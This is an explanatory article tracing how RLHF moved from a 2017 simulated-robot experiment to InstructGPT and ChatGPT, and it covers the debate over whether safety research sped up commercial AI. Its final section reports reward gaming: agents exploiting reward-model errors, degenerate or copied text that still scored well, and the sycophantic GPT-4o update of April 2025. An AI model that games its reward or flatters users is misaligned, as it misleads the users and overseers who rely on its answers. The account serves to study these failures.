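# How AI techniques move from research prototypes into deployed products

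## What counts as a research artifact, a prototype and a product

Artificial intelligence (AI) research produces methods, files and experimental systems, many of which companies, governments and hobbyists put to practical use. This process is usually called transfer. It matters for safety because developers and lawmakers tend to give research systems more latitude and subject products to more testing, liability and regulation.

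In June 2017, researchers at two AI laboratories, OpenAI and DeepMind, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip, and about 900 of these judgments were enough, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Five years later, OpenAI used a later version of the same method to train ChatGPT, its conversational assistant. By July 2026, the company had more than a billion active users by its own count, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Hardly anyone would dispute that the robot was research and that the assistant is a product, but people disagree about how to classify what lies between them.

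### Models, training and reward

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer sets up a network with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts them to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run or alter the model. The common way to alter it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples and takes much less computing power than the original training. Fine-tuning can turn a general model into a customer-service assistant, but it can also remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

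A developer who wants to sell access to a model without handing over its weights can offer an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request to the developer's computers and gets the output back, so the developer can log the traffic and cut a customer off.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. A program, called the agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The usual goal is to maximize the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a little below 1, so that a reward counts for less the later it arrives. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but most tasks have no score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues give the example of a robot that should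 clean a table or scramble an egg, where it is unclear how to calculate a suitable reward from the robot's sensors. They trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict which behavior a person would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward. The whole procedure is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### What moves, and who carries it

A technique is a method that others can reimplement from a description. Christiano and colleagues published their equations, named the RL algorithms they used for each kind of task, and mentioned small practical choices, such as assuming that a human judge answers at random 10% of the time. A competent team could rebuild the method without the original code. Because a published idea can't be recalled, control over a technique has to come either from the decision to publish it or from later rules about what people may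 do with it.

A research artifact is code, data, model weights or a demo that research produces and others can reuse. Artifacts are meant to circulate widely. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, point out that major machine learning conferences encourage researchers to publish code and models with their papers, usually on public repositories such as GitHub and Hugging Face. A laboratory has more options for controlling an artifact than a technique. It can choose who gets a copy, attach a licence, release a small version before a large one, or keep the weights on its own machines behind an API. It loses most of these options once someone downloads a publicly released copy.

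A prototype is a working system built to test a technique and not yet offered for ordinary use. A product is a system that people outside the research can use for ordinary purposes, paid or free. An entire prototype can become a product when its team opens it to the public or installs it for a customer. Someone has to run a prototype, and they can limit who uses it, watch what it does and switch it off. The controls that suit a prototype are therefore much like those for a product.

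Know-how also moves with people. The engineer Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, thought this was the main way it spread. *Science the Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945) called the quality of personnel the most important single factor in scientific and technical work, and in his summary for the president Bush credited a small body of trained scientists with most of the application of new knowledge as well as its creation. The backflip paper fits that view rather well. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, two of its six authors, went on to co-found the AI company Anthropic, and Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, later worked at OpenAI and after that at Anthropic. Employment contracts and confidentiality agreements can slow this transfer, but they protect particular secrets, and an engineer who leaves still knows how to get a training run to work.

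A rule aimed at one of these channels can miss the others. If a regulator in 2017 had inspected the simulated robot, restricted access to its weights and banned its sale, none of this would have affected ChatGPT, because only the technique and the people carried over from that project.

### Five ways of drawing the line

Purpose is the most intuitive test. A system is research if its makers want to find something out, and a product if they want people to use it. The European Union's 2024 AI Act applies this kind of test by exempting systems and models developed solely for scientific research. Wernick and Meding consider the exemption very narrow, because a system that may also serve product development fails the "sole purpose" condition, and research partnerships with companies make such use hard to foresee. Purpose is also hard to verify from outside. A corporate laboratory can want both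 a publication and a product from the same project, and may not know which it will get.

Who has access to a system is easier to observe. By this test, a system is research while only its builders and their collaborators can use it, and becomes a product once outsiders can. The test's weakness is internal use, meaning use of a model by the company that developed it. A company may depend every day on a model that no customer has used, and that model would still count as research.

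Engineers often prefer to classify a system by its maturity, meaning how thoroughly a team has tested it, how reliable its code is, and whether anyone monitors it in operation. Readiness scales, which divide maturity into numbered steps, come from spaceflight.

Developers can also classify a system themselves with a label or a licence. They may call a public system a "research preview", or release weights on terms that allow only non-commercial study. Wernick and Meding suggest that researchers could mark their releases as "pre-compliant research publications", though they add that nobody knows how far disclaimers and licences would limit a researcher's liability. A label is easy to add and shows users what the developer intends, but it doesn't change how the system behaves.

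Finally, a legal trigger is an event that starts a set of duties. The AI Act has two main triggers. Placing a system or model on the market means first supplying it on the EU market. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, including the developer's own use. Either can happen without payment.

The five tests can give different results for the same web page. Suppose a university group trains a model that scores job applications. It publishes a paper and puts up a free page where anyone can paste in a CV and get a score. A banner on the page reads "research demo, not for hiring decisions", but a small employer uses the page to draw up a shortlist.

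| Line drawn by | Result for the demo | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research | The group wants to test and show its method |
| Access | Product | Anyone with a browser can use it |
| Maturity | Prototype | Training is complete, but nobody has tested the system in real hiring or monitors its errors |
| Label or licence | Research | The banner rules out practical use |
| Legal trigger | Probably a product | A free demo can count as supplying an AI system |

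The last row is uncertain, though the applicant with the low score loses the interview either way. Wernick and Meding hold that a demo on a website can be an AI system under the Act, and employment is one of the areas the Act treats as high-risk. But placing a system on the market presupposes a "commercial activity", which under EU guidance on product law excludes occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists. Wernick and Meding read the term broadly enough to include research institutions, partly because a narrow reading would exempt public bodies, which are responsible for many of the high-risk uses. No case law yet confirms their reading.

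### The linear model and readiness levels

All five tests draw on an older picture of how science becomes technology. Bush wrote in 1945 that "basic research is performed without thought of practical ends" and that it is "the pacemaker of technological progress". Later writers turned this into the linear model of innovation, in which basic research leads to applied research and development, and then to production and diffusion. Bush often gets the credit for the model, but Godin (2006), in *The Linear model of innovation*, found its precise source nebulous. Bush's own account is also less linear, since he remarked that many important discoveries came from experiments with quite different aims.

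The separation of pure from applied work had a political use. According to Donald Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, American scientists wanted federal money to continue after the war with much less federal control over what they studied, and they supported both demands with the idea that practical concerns would spoil basic research. Scientists were therefore using the distinction to defend their independence long before anyone tried to use it to protect the public from what they built.

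Stokes's main objection to the linear model is that research and practical use influence each other. Louis Pasteur founded microbiology while working on spoiled wine, anthrax in sheep and rabies in people, and Stokes argues that the science can't be understood apart from those problems. Irving Langmuir won a Nobel Prize for explaining the physics of surfaces that scientists had never seen until General Electric manufactured them. Stokes would replace the single line with two loosely coupled paths, understanding and know-how, each of which sometimes advances the other. The engineer Stephen Kline had proposed another alternative in 1985, in which an unmet market need comes first and designers turn to research when they hit a gap in their knowledge. If either is right, a project may move between research and use several times, and a single checkpoint will catch only some of those moves.

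Readiness levels divide the sequence from research to product into smaller steps. NASA's nine technology readiness levels run from level 1, the observation of basic principles, to level 9, a system proven in operation. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts the idea to machine learning, with ten levels numbered 0 to 9 and a review at the end of each.

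At level 0 a researcher has an idea and some mathematics, and the only reviewer is the head of the laboratory. At level 1 researchers run small experiments with deliberately rough code. Full testing is discouraged at this point because speed matters more. They test under simulated conditions close to the real ones at level 2 and write sturdier prototype code at level 3. Real data become essential at level 4, where product managers often see the project for the first time and the team has to discuss possible harm. Level 5 is the handoff from research to product development. The team writes product-quality code and checks legal compliance at level 6, integrates the system with existing ones at level 7, and runs a trial of the finished system and decides whether to deploy it at level 8. Level 9 is deployment with continuous monitoring. A system made of several parts has the level of its least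 mature part.

Lavin and colleagues expect projects to move backward at times. Their scheme has "switchbacks", returns to an earlier level, and any change to a component of a deployed system must go back to level 7 or below. This answers part of Stokes's objection. The scheme also shows a risk of reusing research code. Someone who builds a service on downloaded level 1 code is relying on code written for quick experiments, and the later reviews happen only if the new owner arranges them.

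According to Lavin and colleagues, engineers in industry more commonly push straight through to deployment and skip the transition stages. Lavin and colleagues are experienced practitioners, several of them at large technology companies, but they were also promoting a remedy, and they don't count how many projects skip which stages.

A high level doesn't guarantee safety either. *RAIL* (2026), a paper on automatically classifying AI readiness, describes a newer scale. The scale's developers interviewed defense experts, who said the classical levels work poorly for AI. The newer scale sets minimum thresholds for alignment (roughly, whether the system pursues the goals its users intend), justified confidence, governance, human readiness and data readiness. In the developers' case studies, commercially mature systems at the top of NASA's scale scored as low as 1 on the newer one.

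### Three assumptions about safety

Anyone who relies on the distinction between research and products to keep people safe makes three assumptions, any one of which could be false even if the other two are true.

The containment assumption is that a prototype affects nobody outside the research. Any case where a prototype changed an outsider's life would be evidence against it, such as a member of the public upset by a test chatbot, a bystander hit by a test vehicle, or the job applicant above. The people who compared backflip clips would not count, since they were taking part in the study. The assumption covers only systems, not the methods used to train them, so the simulated robot satisfied it even though its training method spread.

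Under the timing assumption, serious risk begins only at release. The clearest evidence against it would be serious harm, or a near miss, before any release, for example during training, through internal use or after a theft of weights. A flaw that researchers noticed in a prototype and users later encountered in the product is weaker evidence, because the harm came after release even though the chance to prevent it came earlier. Much also depends on which date counts as release. If a company opens a model to its staff in March, to selected partners in May and to everyone in July, any of the three dates could count.

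The review assumption is that somebody checks safety when a technique, an artifact or a prototype moves into a product. A documented move without any check would count against it, as would a check of the wrong thing, such as code quality alone, or a reviewer with no power to delay the launch. Techniques are especially difficult to assess because a second company can reimplement a published method without the first company's reviewers knowing, in which case the assumption holds only if the second company had its own reviewers check it. A company can also carry out a serious review and publish nothing about it, so a good case against the assumption needs testimony, internal documents or a failure that any competent check would have caught, not just missing paperwork.

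## Learning from human preferences: from simulated robots to InstructGPT

RLHF is a good first case for testing these assumptions. One company, OpenAI, took it from simulated robots to a commercial product in under five years, and the people who did the work have described most of the steps. Several of them worked on it to make AI safer, and some of their peers later accused them of speeding up commercial AI instead.

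### How the 2017 algorithm works

In principle, a person could watch an agent and score everything it does, but reinforcement learning with large networks takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so scoring it all would take too much human time. Christiano and colleagues instead asked people about a small sample of the behavior and trained a reward model to predict how they would judge the rest.

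Three processes run at once:

- The agent acts in its simulated world, and a standard RL algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
- The software cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's behavior and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared, in which case the software drops the pair.
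- A training procedure adjusts the reward model to fit all the answers collected so far.

The agent therefore keeps producing new behavior for people to judge, and their judgments keep changing the reward that the agent is chasing.

To learn from a comparison, the reward model has to turn its scores into a prediction about the person's choice. It gives each moment of a clip a number. Call the sum of these numbers R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

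P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 as a way to get scores from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. If the summed rewards are 2.0 and 1.0, then P = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the gap matters, so sums of 12 and 11 would also give 73%.

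After the person answers, the training procedure calculates a loss, a number that grows with the size of the model's mistake. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's answer. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip.

| The person's answer | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| First clip is better | −ln 0.731 | 0.31 |
| Second clip is better | −ln 0.269 | 1.31 |
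| Equally good | half of each | 0.81 |
| Can't compare | pair discarded | none |

Training adjusts the reward model's weights to lower the total loss over all stored answers. If the person chose the second clip, the adjustment raises the predicted reward for what happened in that clip and lowers it for what happened in the first.

Assuming that judges answer at random 10% of the time limits the effect of careless clicks. With a gap of 10 between the two sums, the plain formula gives the first clip a 99.995% chance of being preferred, and one mistaken click produces a loss of about 10. Under the 10% assumption, the prediction cannot exceed 95%, so the same mistake produces a loss of about 3. The prediction in the worked example drops only slightly, from 73% to 71%.

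Christiano and colleagues also tried to make good use of people's time. They trained three reward models on different samples of the answers, drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Disagreement was a crude measure of uncertainty, and on some tasks choosing pairs this way worked worse than choosing them at random.

### What the robots and games showed

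The first experiments used tasks that already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to score the result. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human answers were enough to nearly match ordinary RL with the true reward. The researchers also ran a version in which a program used the true reward to answer every question correctly. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. On one task they were more useful, because the researchers had asked people to prefer a robot that was "standing upright", which was a useful hint.

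Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human answers per game, the agent learned a good deal on most of them but often did worse than ordinary RL. In Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In the racing game Enduro it beat an agent trained on the real score. An agent exploring at random seldom overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from, but the human judges gave credit for any progress toward overtaking.

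People took three to five seconds per comparison and spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours on each task. They judged less than 1% of what the agent did. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that computing cost about $25 and labor about $36 at the US minimum wage, so further savings on human time would have brought little benefit.

The evidence for human feedback is weaker than the evidence for the method as a whole. Each human result came from a single training run, while the comparison curves averaged three or five runs. Contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm gave the feedback on most of the benchmark tasks, but the researchers gave it for the backflip and the other new behaviors, such as a two-legged robot running on one leg. The method was meant for tasks like these, which had no reward function.

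The experiments also showed that people have to keep answering while the agent trains. When the researchers collected all the answers at the start, the agent began to behave in ways that the reward model's training data didn't cover, and sometimes exploited the model's errors.

### From robots to text

A language model is a network trained on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and it writes by predicting one token after another. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, recalls that he wanted to move to language models almost immediately. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, built a prototype on an older type of network, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around then and in 2018 started a larger team to work on the problem.

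The team published its first results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). They started from a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, with 774 million weights. The model already wrote fluent English, so human feedback only had to steer it. They asked contractors to pick the best of four continuations of a passage, which spread the effort of reading the passage over more answers. They built the reward model from the same language model because judging text requires understanding it.

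They also added a penalty for drifting away from normal writing. If a model trains only to raise a learned score, it can end up producing gibberish that happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore replaced the reward r with

R = r − β log(π / ρ)

where ρ is the probability that the original model gives to a piece of text, π is the probability that the model in training gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the tuned model has become ten times as likely as the original to write a certain sentence. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the sentence loses 0.23 points. On average, this penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It keeps the text coherent and on topic, and keeps the model near the kind of text on which people trained the reward model.

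The method needed little data to change a model's style. With 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerful text and 86% of the time for vivid description. Using 20,000 comparisons gave no clear improvement. Summarization was harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the models had become what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the article and skipped the irrelevant opening. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to the article's first three sentences. The researchers had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying, which is an easy way to be accurate.

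Ziegler and colleagues openly reported how unreliable such judgments are. On four-way choices, where guessing would give 25% agreement, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with their hired labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on one of the summary tasks. They also warned that a good rating from the same labelers who supplied the training data shows only that the model has learned to please them. They released code, a smaller tuned model and some of the human labels, so from 2019 other developers could build on these as well as on the published description.

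In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, returned to summarization. They went back to comparing two outputs at a time, worked more closely with their labelers, and started RL from a model already trained on examples. Christiano, who had taken over the team by then, writes that this follow-up polished the method until it "seemed to be production-ready". Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's product, and this effort later became a separate team under Ryan Lowe.

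### InstructGPT

OpenAI's product at that point was an API for GPT-3, a language model with up to 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 had been trained to predict web text, which is a different task from following a user's instructions. Customers could often get it to follow an instruction by putting a few worked examples before their request, but it also produced false statements and sometimes abusive text.

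In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this in three stages. They hired about 40 contractors, using a screening test that measured, among other things, how well candidates could spot harmful text.

In the first stage, the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, a method called supervised fine-tuning. In the second, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used every pairwise comparison in each ranking, 36 for a ranking of nine outputs, to train a reward model with the same loss as in 2017. In the last stage, the imitation model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an RL algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the imitation model to score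 higher. The team kept the penalty for drift. They also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because without it the model got worse at certain academic tests, a decline they called an "alignment tax".

They named the result InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the version with 175 billion weights to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The labelers also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. A separate group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often.

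The effects on safety were more mixed. On tasks such as summarizing, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT invented material 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. While labelers were producing training data, the team told them to favor helpfulness to the user, even when a request might be harmful. Labelers were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. The team left the harder question of when a model should refuse a request for later work.

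### When customers became part of the experiment

Most of the prompts used to train InstructGPT came from OpenAI's own customers. Contractors wrote the first batch because few people sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT on demonstrations alone and put it on the API in January 2021. Customers could try it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with the models, where OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it might train on their data. OpenAI then trained the next models on the contractors' answers to these prompts and their rankings of the models' outputs. Its annotators removed personal details from every prompt before adding it to the training set. Ouyang and colleagues used no data from customers' finished applications.

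By the access test, InstructGPT was a product for about a year before OpenAI announced it. OpenAI made it the default on the API in January 2022, and *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described this as the first use of the company's alignment research in its product. Throughout the year before the announcement, outsiders used the system and supplied its training data. They had consented to the data collection, which makes them a little like the people who compared backflip clips. But they were also using an imperfect model for their own purposes, so its outputs reached people outside the research.

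The beta gave the team prompts that matched real demand, which a laboratory without customers would have struggled to get. For comparison, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, and labelers preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78% and 79% of the time. The public collections leaned toward tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification, while 57% of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

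OpenAI checked safety before it changed the default models on its API. It measured truthfulness, toxicity and bias, reviewed customers' applications before they went live, and monitored for misuse. However, the models on the API were not exactly the ones in the paper. OpenAI explained in a footnote to the announcement that it had trained them on the same human data with a "similar but slightly different" method, which it would describe later. The published measurements were therefore good evidence about models closely related to the deployed ones, which OpenAI may have tested separately.

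At first, labelers marked whether an output was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because labelers had to guess too much about how someone would use the text, especially since Playground prompts didn't come from a finished application. They asked instead about features visible in the text, such as violent content or insults to a protected group. These questions produced more dependable ratings but didn't cover the consequences of use, which were left to the separate review of each application.

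Fortune (2022) reported that because InstructGPT followed instructions so well, someone could easily teach it to be more racist or sexist. OpenAI still judged it much less likely than GPT-3 to produce unwanted output, and the customers who tested the beta much preferred it.

### Did safety research speed up commercial AI?

InstructGPT's results gave OpenAI a commercial reason to use RLHF, in addition to the existing safety reason. The fine-tuning took less than 2% of the computing power and data used in the original training, and labelers preferred a small model with it to a much larger one without it. After ChatGPT's success in late 2022, some people worried about advanced AI concluded that research intended to make AI safe had mainly helped companies sell it.

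In January 2023 Christiano published his defence of RLHF research, though he had never thought of RLHF as a complete solution. People find it hard to judge the consequences of an action, and a capable system might behave well only until it could misbehave without consequences. But the remedies that interested him also relied on training from expensive human judgments, and before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought this was impractical. He argued that showing it worked would let people move on to the harder problems and test their theories on real systems.

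On acceleration, he argued that RLHF had not yet been very important to companies' revenue. He said that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that somebody else would have developed RLHF as it became more valuable. He also thought holding it back would have gained little time, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and investment would then have jumped once they noticed.

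The main critic in the comments, whom Christiano calls Oliver, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was roughly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of its success to RLHF.

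Christiano and Oliver first disagreed about what had made ChatGPT popular. Christiano had seen comparisons of two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which had only supervised tuning, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. The comparisons suggested a real but modest difference. He thought it mattered more that ChatGPT talked directly to ordinary users, that it was easy to try, and that the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were. Oliver answered that good dialogues for a model to imitate would have been much harder to collect, and that RLHF gave finer control over what a chatbot must not say, the problem that had made earlier chatbots fail. He later cited Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot as an example of a product without RLHF, but this relied on outsiders' guesses about its training, and Christiano thought Microsoft had just trained it badly.

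InstructGPT's labelers preferred the full RLHF model to the one trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time, a clear advantage for the later training stages. But a preference rate measures how often one answer beats another and gives little indication of how much better it is. An average over ordinary prompts is even less informative about the rare, embarrassing answers that can make a product fail.

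The other disagreement was over whether someone else would have done the work. Christiano thought someone probably would have, and named John Schulman, whose OpenAI team he believed had built ChatGPT, as a person who would have found RLHF or something equally good. Oliver replied that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have set up RLHF, and that it had hired many of the same people. Conjecture, an AI safety company, listed Christiano's reasoning among "dangerous" arguments because, it said, markets approach efficiency only under heavy competition. The history seems to favor the critics, at least for the early years. In 2023, six years after publication, the main users were still OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, all of which had employed some of the 2017 paper's authors. Although the method had been published with working code, it spread slowly to laboratories without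 people who already knew it. ChatGPT's success would soon give those laboratories a reason to learn it.

Oliver based his $10 billion figure on rough guesses. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including large companies' internal spending. He guessed that this total could vary by about half, and that half of the variation depended on which products succeeded. Products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and he thought ChatGPT could plausibly account for 8% to 20% of that. Christiano had first thought the claim referred to a much smaller amount of investment. Once he saw the broad definition, he said he could probably accept an increase of 2% to 5%.

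They then estimated how much the extra investment would speed up AI development. Christiano guessed that without the ChatGPT release, powerful AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later. He based this on the size of the increase in investment, with some allowance for ChatGPT's other effects. Oliver guessed 8 to 16 weeks. He multiplied the effect of the money by three to five because he assumed it would go more directly into building general AI than most AI investment does. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, and worried that more companies in the race would make regulation harder.

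Both ranges describe the release of ChatGPT, a larger event than the invention of RLHF. Oliver attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, and Christiano attributed much less. In a footnote added long afterwards, Christiano estimated his own contribution from 2017 to 2020, including early work on training language models, at "a few days" of acceleration, which he called a wild guess. None of these figures was measured, and the difference between days and months depends mostly on how replaceable one thinks the people and the product were.

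Estimates of RLHF's effect on ChatGPT may also miss a larger effect. Christiano conceded in the discussion that the best argument for harm was that safety-minded people had helped train language models at all. Dario Amodei, who managed him at OpenAI, has said that the models were scaled up because smaller ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. If that is right, a safety project helped create the demand for larger models.

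### What remains of RLHF in 2026

Developers still use human comparisons, but usually as one part of a longer process. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace changes in the training that follows a model's first pass through web text. In 2022 and 2023 the standard was InstructGPT's sequence of imitation, reward model and RL. By 2024 developers of open models such as Llama 3 and Tülu 3 had settled on imitation followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO adjusts the language model directly on the human comparisons, using a formula derived from the Bradley-Terry model, so it needs no separate reward model. Companies with closed models were by then running many stages of RLHF.

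The open recipes of 2024 also added RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's output and the result is used as the reward. The program might compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run tests on code. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made large-scale RL of this kind central to training R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In 2026 some developers have begun to train many specialist models and then combine them by distillation, training one model to reproduce the specialists' outputs. Lambert and Timbers think recipes have changed more in the past year than in the three years before.

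Reward models fitted to human preferences are still basic material for people entering the field. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2*, part of a course by Nathan Lambert, covers them right after instruction tuning and shows how to use their scores to select a model's best answers for further training. Programs can check proofs and code, but developers still need some way to learn what people prefer for tasks that are hard to check automatically, such as writing a tactful letter of condolence.

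## Reward gaming: a weakness seen in the prototypes and again in ChatGPT

RLHF replaces a goal that nobody can write down with a proxy, a score that a network learned from examples. The score tends to match people's judgment on outputs like those they rated, but it can be badly wrong about others. Training pushes a model toward whatever scores highest, so the model can learn to produce outputs that score well without being good, which researchers call reward gaming or reward hacking. OpenAI's researchers ran into it in their 2017 and 2019 prototypes, and ChatGPT's users saw a form of it in April 2025.

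A reward model can mispredict how raters would judge an output, and more ratings can usually fix that. But raters can also approve of outputs that aren't good, and then more ratings only make the reward model better at predicting their mistaken judgments.

### What the prototypes revealed

Christiano and colleagues found that a reward model for the video game Pong made wrong predictions when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. A program that knew the true score judged the comparisons, so careless judging did not cause the failure.

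Language models offered more opportunities for reward gaming. In a controlled test, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human raters with a program trained to tell positive product reviews from negative ones. When they removed the penalty for drifting from normal writing, the model continued a tender passage from a novel with "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Even with the penalty, the researchers had to choose a balance, because a weaker penalty raised the score but made the prose less natural.

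The summarization results of Ziegler and colleagues suggested a problem with how their labelers judged summaries. The "smart copiers" copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, yet labelers preferred their summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. When the researchers checked for accuracy themselves, 26 of 30 post summaries and 29 of 30 article summaries passed, but they doubted that this explained such a strong preference. They suspected that some labelers mainly checked for copying, which is quick to do, and admitted that their quality control had missed it. If so, the reward model had correctly learned to favor copying because the labelers did.

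A coding mistake in the same project showed how effectively training could optimize for a bad reward. A software change reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored the text people would rate lowest. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the mistake also reversed the sign of the drift penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker stop the assembly line, so that any labeler could halt a bad run.

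In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarization and measured how far a model could be optimized against a learned score before quality suffered. They trained models with progressively weaker drift penalties. As the penalty weakened, labelers' ratings of the summaries rose and then fell, while the reward model kept predicting improvement. In 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, connected the problem to sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which it found in five AI assistants. In the human preference data it analyzed, raters were more likely to favor an answer that matched the user's views, and they sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

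### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how one of them went wrong. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of users, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it alone.

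OpenAI already trained its models on a mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added another, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. This signal is informative because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

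OpenAI didn't publish the weights it gave to each signal, but invented numbers show how such a shift can work. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and training compares a candid answer with a flattering one:

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total at 80% main, 20% thumbs | Total at 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

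Neither answer has changed, but training now favors the flattering one. If a single change had moved the balance only to 65% and 35%, the candid answer would still have scored higher, by about 0.83 to 0.74. Two such changes together would have put the flattering answer ahead, even though a developer testing either one alone would have seen nothing wrong.

The update then went through OpenAI's usual review. Results were generally good on offline evaluations, fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as math, coding and chat. Results were also good in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy.

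Expert testers also talked to the model, a step that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said that its behavior felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It launched the update because the users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

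The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this fault because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. If users rate flattery highly, a flattering model will do well in both training and testing. Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2019 about evaluating a model with the same people whose ratings trained it.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that the model was not only flattering users but also validating their doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. That night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term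 feedback and said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI said it would block a launch over behavioral problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, even when its metrics looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had said little about this one because it expected users to barely notice the change.

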